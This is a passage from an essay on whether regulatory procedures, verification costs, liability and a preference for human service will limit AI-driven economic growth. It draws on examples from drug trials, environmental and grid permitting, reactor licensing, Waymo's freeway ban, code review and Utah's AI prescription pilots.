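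Amodei's one year is too short for rentosertib's trials, but a total of two or three years would not be biologically impossible. Teslo is right that better molecules alone won't achieve that. Someone would have to open many more trial sites, prepare each trial before the previous one ended, and review the results as they arrived.

Only part of the avoidable delay is procedural in the sense used here. Regulatory review clearly is, and so are ethics committee approvals and the seven years that the bone density project spent in the FDA's process. Recruitment is mostly a capacity problem, which more money, more staff or better software could ease without changing the law. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* suggests how much the organisation of trials matters. In its model, based on a real trial programme for the nerve disease ALS, a combined Phase II and III trial takes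 37 months instead of the usual 6.7 years for separate trials. The controlled part lasts only six months for each patient.

Researchers need tens of thousands of patient-years to test whether an osteoporosis drug of ordinary effectiveness prevents fractures, and even instant regulatory decisions would not reduce that number. They could enrol more people and follow each for less time, but they would learn less about harms that appear late. Proving that a drug meant to slow ageing helps people live longer could take decades.

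Whether a trial is a procedure or a biological necessity also depends on what people already know. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi, discusses biosimilars, which are near copies of biological medicines. Laboratory comparisons can sometimes show so clearly that a copy behaves like the original that another trial of its effectiveness adds little, and requiring one is a procedural delay. But if a drug acts on an Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has tested in people, only a trial can show whether it helps.

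Better AI models could move more drugs into the first group if they had more data from human trials. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early trials to learn how drugs behave in the body. These can finish fairly quickly, but the large trials that confirm a drug's benefit will stay slow until someone finds an acceptable early marker for the disease.

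## Do permits and operating licences hold back construction, energy and driverless cars?

AI may change little in housing, energy, transport and health unless governments also change their rules. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado examined what was holding back each of the biggest sectors of the American economy. Land-use policy held back housing, and the cost of clinical trials held back health. In energy, anyone who wanted to build a wind farm, a pipeline or a power line faced years of delay and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over land had been illegal for 50 years, and the government opposed cutting the crews of cargo trains by even one person. Computers and the internet had fixed none of these problems, and Dourado saw no reason to expect more of AI. He was sure that AI would disrupt media, where nobody needs a permit, but media make up only about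 2% of world output.

The four sectors are large enough that slow progress in them could limit growth across the economy. Health care accounts for roughly 18% of US GDP and housing about 16%, and transport and energy bring the total above 40%. If the four sectors made up 40% of costs and their productivity never improved, while everything else became infinitely productive, the ceiling formula of the Jones–Tonetti model implies that total output would rise by 48% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, and by 150% with a σ of 0.5.

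But permits don't hold back everything in these sectors. Most spending on housing is rent on existing homes, or its equivalent for owners. Some of Dourado's examples, such as the commission of nearly 6% that estate agents take on most sales, are not permits.

Company data fit Dourado's view that a shortage of ideas is not the main problem, but they don't show that rules are. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied American firms over more than four decades. They found that firms got at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before and that ideas still helped them grow, but that something common to all firms was pulling growth down. Slower workforce growth and slower copying of the best firms could also explain the slowdown, and another study found that federal regulation alone could not explain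 why American business has become less dynamic.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, fund it or let it use federal land. Minor actions get a "categorical exclusion", which takes days or weeks. Actions likely to do significant harm need a full environmental impact statement, and the rest need an environmental assessment.

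The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took 13 to 14 years. These figures measure elapsed time, including pauses, even those the applicant caused.

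*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that low-carbon energy projects took a median of 2.75 years, though solar projects took only 1.75. It also found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91% of about 32,000 energy-related actions. That share understates the law's burden, because many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, and one large transmission line can matter more than hundreds of such actions.

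Much of the delay seems to come from the number of offices involved. Ruple (2026) surveyed people who work on NEPA environmental reviews for *Practitioner Perspectives on NEPA Implementation and Permitting Reform*, and they named late or inadequate coordination between agencies as the leading cause of delay. They also thought that information from contractors did the most to speed reviews up, but 64% of them are environmental consultants, which may partly explain that view.

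Some of the wait for approval comes after the environmental study is complete, so agencies can shorten it without doing the study faster. For gas pipelines, the time between the finished environmental documents and the federal approval order fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 under President Trump, according to an analysis in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*.

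The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. It cites a 2011 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found little data to show that the environmental review law was a major cause. The lack of data doesn't prove that review causes little delay, but the Center is probably right about the average project, which never needs a full environmental impact statement. New housing seldom needs one either, and its main obstacle is local zoning, which the federal figures leave out.

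### Connecting to the grid

A new power plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator first works out what new lines or equipment the plant would require and who should pay for them (Berkeley Lab, *Queued Up*, 2025). Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had applied a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). But the median time in the queue tripled from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association.

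Not all of this time is spent on procedure. Berkeley Lab figures from July 2026, reported by the American Public Power Association, show that it takes well over three years to get from application to a signed connection agreement. That leaves nearly two years for construction and any other steps that follow. Developers also need land, customers, finance and equipment, any of which can be delayed.

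Projects that nobody will build make the queue longer. Only 13% of the capacity proposed in applications from 2000 to 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it. New federal rules push weak projects out sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024.

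Comparing Texas with the rest of the US helps separate delays caused by procedure from those caused by equipment shortages. Power plants wait less time to connect to the grid in Texas, by about two years according to a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues* attributes the shorter waits partly to the Texas grid not being subject to federal connection procedures. Equipment shortages are unlikely to explain the difference, because Texan developers buy turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Texas saves time by connecting a plant before the wider network can always carry its power, then cutting the plant's output when the lines are full, so the owner can start earlier but takes on more risk.

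The queue delays power plants but has not stopped the grid from growing. Developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

The delay does more harm when demand jumps. By mid-2026, gas plants totalling 305 GW were in the queue, 66% more than at the end of 2024. Yet the U.S. Energy Information Administration listed only 6.3 GW of new gas capacity for 2026. Instant permission would not close that gap, because manufacturers of large gas turbines already have years of orders to fill and developers would still have to build the plants.

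### Licensing a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has become much faster at approving reactor construction. It used to list 36 months as the typical time for a construction permit, according to Utility Dive. The six recent reviews below took a median of 18 months. The first four are from an NRC list, which also gives the planned times for the other two. The actual times for those two are from NRC (2026) and Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026).

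| Construction permit | Months planned | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos, Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer | 27 | 18 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River | 17 | 14 |
| Dow and X-energy, Long Mott | 18 | 18 |

Better organisation explains much of the improvement. The NRC used to run reviews one after another and now runs them side by side. According to its *Report to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget*, it finished the environmental review for TerraPower's reactor in 17 months instead of the planned 24, using 8,000 hours of staff time instead of 15,000. Those 8,000 hours equal about three people working full time for 17 months. More reviewers would cost very little compared with a reactor, so lack of money need not limit how many environmental reviews the NRC can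 do at once.

The 18 months exclude X-energy's earlier talks with the NRC about its design, which began in 2018, and the separate operating licence that the Long Mott plant still needs before anyone can load fuel. But builders don't always wait for a permit before starting work. TerraPower began building the non-nuclear parts of its plant in June 2024, soon after the review began, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

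A permit does not guarantee that a reactor will be built, either. Dow said that receiving the permit was not a final decision to build Long Mott, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*. If Dow decides not to build it, faster licensing will have saved no time.

### Data centres and the choice of site

In Latham-Proença's model economy, where machines do all the work, a five-year wait for every new machine cuts growth from 18% a year to about 8%. New power plants wait nearly that long to connect to the grid. But most machines don't need a new power plant of their own, so the grid queue should slow growth much less, unless electricity becomes an AI economy's scarcest input.

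Data centres could make that happen. In Texas, companies have asked to connect large new electricity users totalling 226 GW, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, and data centres account for about 77% of the 226 GW, according to Clean Power Press (2026). The state's record demand is about 86 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. If data centres were completed at the same low rate as power plants have been, their 174 GW of requests would shrink to about 23 GW, which is still as much as all the generating capacity Texas added in 2024 and 2025.

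The federal government can remove only some of the procedures. President Trump has ordered faster federal permits for data centres, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), but a data centre on private land depends mostly on local permission. A county can refuse to rezone the land or declare a moratorium, which stops all applications while officials write new rules. Several American towns and counties declared moratoriums in 2026. The developer loses the site and the months spent on it, but the industry loses much less unless so many places refuse that good sites run out.

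Builders can often get around slow permits, and solar developers usually avoid the slowest one. About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no federal environmental review. Zapatka and Landau cite an earlier study which found that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement. Developers also have other reasons to choose private land, so these figures don't show how many chose it to avoid the review.

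The surge of requests in Texas suggests that data-centre developers also favour places with quicker connections, although some of them will have applied in other states too. Others generate their own power. xAI ran gas turbines beside its first data centre in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection. A company that does this can start before the grid connection is ready, but it has to wait for turbines and usually needs an air-pollution permit. Developers can also build data centres abroad, since the output travels by cable, though export controls on chips limit where.

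Review times understate the effect of a procedure that developers can avoid, because the times cover only proposed projects. They leave out the solar farm that a developer never planned because the sunniest land was federal, and the extra cost of building on the second-best site.

### Driverless cars

A taxi company can't avoid a local rule by moving elsewhere, because it has to operate where its passengers are. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. According to its own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

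Waymo has expanded one area and one type of road at a time. By November 2026 it operated in 13 areas and used freeways in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to keep them out of construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows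 that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, which California's order did not require.

The ban is consistent with the good safety record, because a fleet can be very safe on average and still handle one rare situation badly. Cars running the same software also make the same mistakes, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but road workers have little protection from a car that drives into their site at freeway speed.

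The economic cost so far seems small, because the department barred the cars only from freeways and left the city service running. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo's cars have 80% fewer. Every million freeway miles that passengers travel with a human driver instead would cause about 0.8 extra injury crashes. The ban makes people safer only if it prevents more harm than that in construction zones, and a handful of incidents without injuries is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

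The limit on Waymo is mostly technical, because a car that recognised every closure would not have caused these incidents. The procedural part is the time it takes to prove that the cars are safe. The train crew rule that Dourado mentions is closer to a purely procedural bottleneck, because no improvement in the train would satisfy it.

Collecting enough evidence about rare accidents can take a long time. American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 80 to 90 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fatal crashes less often, a company would need them to drive about three times that distance, roughly 250 million miles, without one. That would take more than twelve years for a fleet of 400 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year, and fifteen months for a fleet of 4,000. A regulator who keeps a fleet small for safety therefore also delays the evidence that could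 justify a larger one. California's order covers testing as well as passenger rides, so Waymo can't use the state's freeways to show that it has fixed the problem.

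## When does AI's work still need a person to check it, answer for it or be present?

Most office work needs no permit or clinical trial, so AI could in principle take it over much faster than it could speed up drug development or house building. But people need to know that a contract or software is right before they rely on it, somebody has to answer for the mistakes, and some customers prefer to deal with a person.

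### The cost of checking

As AI makes work cheap, growth may come to depend on how much of that work people can check, according to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

Ten times as much computing power cuts the cost of having AI do a task by 90% but doesn't change the cost of having a person check it. Mistakes take milliseconds to show up in code that won't run and years in a start-up investment. Experienced people can check work faster because they can often foresee how it will turn out, but their checking gets no cheaper if their wages rise as quickly as their efficiency.

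Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than a worker, and they can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the task is worth. Work falls into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions it meets.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

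Better AI moves work from the bottom row to the top. In the Runaway Risk Zone, AI does the work for almost nothing, but checking its quality is too expensive for anyone. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use the work unchecked rather than wait.

Suppose an AI writes a report for $1, an expert would charge $600 to check it, and a human author would charge $500 for a report without mistakes. One AI report in twenty contains an error that costs the firm $2,000. An unchecked AI report then costs the firm $101 on average, which gives it good reason to use one. But if each error also costs the firm's clients $20,000, the average combined cost is $1,101, and hiring the human author would be cheaper for the firm and its clients together.

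A second AI could check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If both miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through, and the firm is more confident in the work than it should be.

The warning about unchecked work is more convincing than the claim that verification strictly caps the value of AI. The paper's production function combines measurable work, which AI can do, with human judgement, and sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them to one. If measurable work and human judgement had equal weight, and checked AI labour made measurable work ten times as plentiful, effective labour would more than triple with no extra human judgement. Verification would impose a hard cap only if σ were below one, or if the checkable share of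 AI's work shrank as fast as that work grew.

In the model, any check that a computer can run, such as a software test, is also treated as ordinary automated work. The remaining checking needs people by definition, so only evidence can show how much of it there is.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) uses the same idea to predict that AI will raise productivity less than computers did. Frey points out that a spreadsheet can carry a bad number forward but doesn't invent arithmetic, whereas AI can make plausible errors. People therefore still need the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. The net gain is the time they save on the draft minus the time they spend checking it, and Frey calls that checking time the "verification tax".

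Frey contrasts two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, in standardised work where a good answer is easy to recognise. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI. But the programming trial used tools from early 2025, and the programmers also lost time to prompting and waiting, so the 19% is a poor estimate of how much time checking adds today.

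Frey's legal example fits the theory less well than it seems to, because it is better evidence that people skip checks than that checks take a lot of work. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found. Looking up a citation takes little work, so the firm could easily have checked them before filing.

### A company that doubled its output of code

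Software is the best place to test these arguments, because companies record who wrote each change and who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The company reached the goal in the tenth month.

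| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| All pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If people had reviewed the same share of changes as before and reviewers had worked no faster, the company could have accepted only 1.5 times as many changes as before, about half as many as it did accept. Instead, it relaxed human review. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

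This is close to what Catalini and colleagues predicted, except that AI reviewed most of the changes, so few went in unchecked.

Frey's tax also appeared in review times, as AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Even so, He et al.'s main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%, with company-wide trends explaining the rest of the doubling. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. Old code may be harder to check, but the newer projects also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference too.

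The evidence on defects is reassuring but thin. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. These measures also miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. AI's share of the code rose fastest after November 2025, so hidden faults had less than six months to appear.

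The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Still, the case shows that a human check can stop limiting output within months when no law requires it. It is too early to tell whether the company was right to relax the check, because the looser check may have missed faults that nobody has found yet.

The number of people who can check AI's work might also shrink. Catalini and colleagues cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will learn enough to catch mistakes that look like expert work. This would take years to matter, and Catalini and colleagues think practising on AI simulations could replace some of the lost experience.

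### Seventeen million lines in a day

Mathematicians can check proofs with much less human effort. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a person would have needed about 24 years of full-time work to check it.

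Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. But the statement and its definitions are short, and they would stay the same length even if the proof were ten times as long. Liang's claim that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task therefore does not hold for formal proofs.

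Little office work is like this. A computer can prove that a payroll program follows its specification, but if the specification contains the wrong tax rule, the program will still pay people the wrong amount. For a business strategy or a difficult diagnosis, nobody can write down in advance exactly what would count as correct. Checking will probably become cheap first where people can turn their requirements into tests, as in much of programming and engineering, and stay expensive where only the outcome reveals a mistake.

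### Who answers for a mistake?

Even when AI's work is nearly always right, somebody has to pay for the harm when it isn't. In medicine, that person has usually been a doctor, who approves each decision. In a Utah pilot, an AI made by Nolla Health can give adults a first prescription for acne cream without a visit to a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The doctor's role shrinks in three stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

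| Stage | What the doctor does | Does the patient wait for the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| First, 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Yes |
| Second, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after they have gone out | No |
| Third | Reviews a sample every week | No |

The second stage removes the delay but saves little of the doctor's time. The third stage also raises capacity, because a doctor who checked a sample of one in ten prescriptions could supervise ten times as many patients. The low price probably depends on reaching the third stage, since two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $5, the entire monthly fee.

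A doctor stays responsible at every stage. In the pilots described in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, the company must self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and patients keep their right to sue. The same page describes somewhat different stages for pilots like Nolla's, which start with two doctors approving every prescription and end with monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. Liability therefore requires someone with a licence and enough money to pay claims, but that person doesn't have to look at every case.

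Insurance can replace review once someone knows how often errors occur. If one acne prescription in 1,000 led to a claim of $2,000, the expected cost would be $2 a prescription, less than the $5 cost of a review.

Estimating the rate of serious harm takes many cases. If the first 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 prescriptions without any. The first stage can catch an AI that is often wrong, but it can't show that serious harm is rare. That may be acceptable for acne cream, and Utah's AI office asks for more evidence as the possible harm increases.

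An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, has moved slowly. Doctors were originally to approve the first 250 patients' renewals and review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state later changed the requirement to 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, so ten groups would need 2,500. After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal.

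A pilot like Nolla's needs doctors to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time to leave its first stage, but an AI that made no mistakes could still miss that target because doctors disagree with one another. In early results reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

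Doctors have also resisted. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused, on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (see Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). That defence weakens at each later stage. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to this change from continuous to occasional human review.

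Utah can also suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might count as a medical device under federal law and need the FDA's permission. Each agreement covers one company and one product, for at most three years including extensions. The pilots show how occasional audits could replace a compulsory signature, but Utah's legislature would have to change the law to make that permanent.

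The evidence is much stronger in breast-cancer screening. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

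Interim results showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Dropping the second reader from every scan would have cut it by 50%, so the trial achieved most of the reduction possible while a person still looked at each scan. The same radiologists could read about 1.8 times as many scans. To cover much more than twice as many, they would have to read faster or leave some scans without a human reader.

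The trial also suggests that a second check is more useful when it fails in different ways from the first. Two radiologists, like two similar AIs, may overlook the same faint shadow because their training is similar. Software may detect the shadow the radiologists overlook but miss something else.

Human sign-off shrank in both places because people collected evidence, and how quickly they could do that depended on how soon mistakes showed. A bad reaction to acne cream appears within days or weeks. A cancer that a radiologist missed may not appear until just before the next screening, which can be two years away. Mistakes in a bridge or a pension plan could take decades to show, so human sign-off is likely to last longest in that kind of work.

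### When people want a person

Patients who insist on a doctor because a doctor can be sued may accept a machine once an insurer agrees to cover its mistakes, but those who want company on a bad night in hospital probably won't, because the person is part of what they want. Moll and Imas expect demand for such relational goods to hold down growth even if AI can do everything else.

The strength of the preference varies a lot between services. In an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company had either chatbots or people call more than 6,000 customers to sell them loans. The chatbots sold as well as experienced staff when customers weren't told they were talking to a machine, but sales fell by about 80% when the chatbots said so at the start of the call. The customers evidently cared about who was calling as well as the offer, although many of them had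 probably never dealt with a capable machine at the time.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel found almost the opposite in 2025, in an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human one, 78% chose the AI. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire, and they were more likely to make offers to applicants interviewed by AI. Those applicants were also more likely to stay in the job. Some applicants may find an AI interviewer less intimidating or easier to schedule.

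Neither experiment measured how much more people would pay for a person, and good evidence on that is scarce. Existing market prices don't isolate this premium. A private tutor costs far more than a textbook, but the tutor also explains things better, notices confusion and makes the pupil do the work. An AI tutor might do the first two. If it did, only the extra amount families still paid for a human tutor would measure their preference for a person.

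An AI could work out and draft a good deal, but a supplier may still want to meet the buyer's chief executive in person before agreeing to a ten-year contract. This is partly a preference for dealing with people and partly a need for someone who can commit the company and be held to the agreement. The second reason should matter less as the law settles when an AI can bind the firm it works for.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, predicts that value will move towards human relationships as cognitive work becomes cheap. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), which is based on a talk by Coyle, uses lighting as a precedent. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second of work, and electricity generation is now only about 2% of British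 GDP. This history is good evidence that AI's share of spending could shrink, but weaker evidence that the money would go to human relationships, since it could also go to land, energy or status goods.

The Baumol effect gives an idea of how such a shift would develop. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on services they want a person to provide, and productivity in those services never rises. Productivity in everything else grows 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5.

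| Years from now | Share of spending on human services | Growth per year | Income compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 1 times |
| 29 | 50% | 5% | 6 times |
| 58 | 80% | 2% | 16 times |

After 58 years, growth is back to the historical 2%, but people are 16 times as rich. If they had been just as happy with machines for everything, measured income would have risen about 256-fold. Most of that gap isn't a loss to them, because they could have machine carers and teachers for almost nothing but choose to pay for people. A government that forced them to switch would raise measured growth but make them worse off.

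Measured growth can also miss improvements in human services. If AI does a nurse's paperwork and the nurse spends the extra time talking to patients, the patients are better off, but statisticians who count treatments or hours of care would record little or no gain.

In some cases the preference for a human does reduce welfare. Customers who turn down a good loan only because they wrongly expect a machine to cheat them would be better off with more accurate beliefs. People who want human service mainly because their neighbours can't afford it gain only at the neighbours' expense. A profession can also turn other people's preference into a rule, which then becomes a procedural bottleneck. If the law requires a human teacher for every lesson, for example, families who would happily use cheap AI tuition can't.

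A preference for dealing with a person also matters more when other work has to wait for it. A family that wants a human carer doesn't delay anyone else's work, but a landowner who will discuss a power line only with a person they have met several times can delay every factory that needs the electricity.

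## Can the procedures be speeded up, moved or skipped?

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman argues that procedures would give way once AI and robots could expand an economy very fast. A landowner or a licensing board can hold up an ordinary project for years without much outcry, but it should be harder to hold up something that would make a whole country ten times richer.

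Shulman accepts that procedures are costly today, and that limits on building in New York and San Francisco have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction. But a local government gains little by allowing one more block of flats, and a country could gain far more by allowing the construction that an AI economy needs. If the United States forbade that construction and the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold by allowing it, Shulman thinks the Emirates would allow it, and stricter countries would then come under pressure to change. A country that held back might also fall far behind militarily. Voters who knew that science could soon cure the diseases killing them would demand the cures. Cheap AI lawyers and officials would help with the remaining paperwork.

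Safety rules made nuclear power uncompetitive in most countries, although it kills far fewer people than coal or gas. Shulman answers this apparent counterexample by arguing that countries gave up little when they restricted it. Nuclear electricity was not ten times cheaper than the alternatives, France could not export it to the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did matter militarily, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them.

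*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives a reason to doubt that one permissive country is enough. It argues that nuclear rules applying only in the United States seem to have slowed research worldwide. If strict rules in the largest market discourage companies from developing a technology, permissive countries have less to adopt. This seems less likely with AI, since companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

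Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that people want more safety as they get richer, so a boom could lead them to demand a slowdown. Shulman agrees that doubling the economy every year might be wiser than doubling it every month, but says the great powers would have to agree to slow down together, because each country would fear that the others were going faster. He considers it debatable whether the chance of such an agreement is 10% or 90%, but thinks housing rules in rich cities are little evidence either way. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave open how strongly governments would regulate.

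Shulman's argument is more convincing about whether procedures will give way than about when. If one country grows 30% a year and its neighbour 2%, the first country's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of 3.4 in five years. If the first grows 10% a year instead, the factor is 2.1 after ten years. Voters and generals need time to notice such a gap, and legislatures need time to respond. The argument is therefore compatible with procedures lasting another five or ten years.

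Competition between countries also does more to speed up procedures for data centres, which can move abroad, than for hospitals or housing. The Emirates seem able to change rules quickly. In Digital Watch's *Regulating at the Speed of Code* (2026), a summary of a panel discussion, an Emirati minister says the country updated 90% of its laws in four years, though that figure doesn't measure how much faster anything became.

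### Eleven months for a vaccine

Covid vaccines are the best evidence that procedures can be speeded up. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December that year. The table compares this timeline with Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates for a typical new drug.

| Stage | Typical new drug | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
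|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | 3 months |
| Phases I and II | 44 months | 3 months |
| Phase III, up to the application | 26 months | 4 months |
| FDA review | 16 months | 3 weeks |
| Total | 117 months | 11 months |

The faster review accounts for only about 15 of the 106 months saved. Most of the saving came from fast trial recruitment and overlapping stages. The comparison overstates the saving a little, because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, which followed in August 2021. The vaccine also drew on years of earlier work on messenger RNA and on related coronaviruses.

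Several conditions made this speed possible, and few of them hold for most medicines. The disease was widespread, so the trial produced a result quickly. About 43,000 people took part, and those in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year. The final analysis used 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

Government money also helped speed up Covid-19 vaccines. In July 2020 the American government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised its vaccine, and it paid other companies to start production before their trials ended. Companies normally wait for one result before they pay for the next stage, because most candidates fail.

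The FDA also gave the vaccines priority over other work. It postponed most routine factory inspections in March 2020, though mainly to protect its inspectors. An agency can speed up a few products by moving its best people onto them, but it can't do this for every product.

The FDA kept the safety check. It wanted at least half of the participants observed for two months after their last dose, since most serious reactions to vaccines appear within that time. This set a minimum length for the trial that more money or staff could not reduce.

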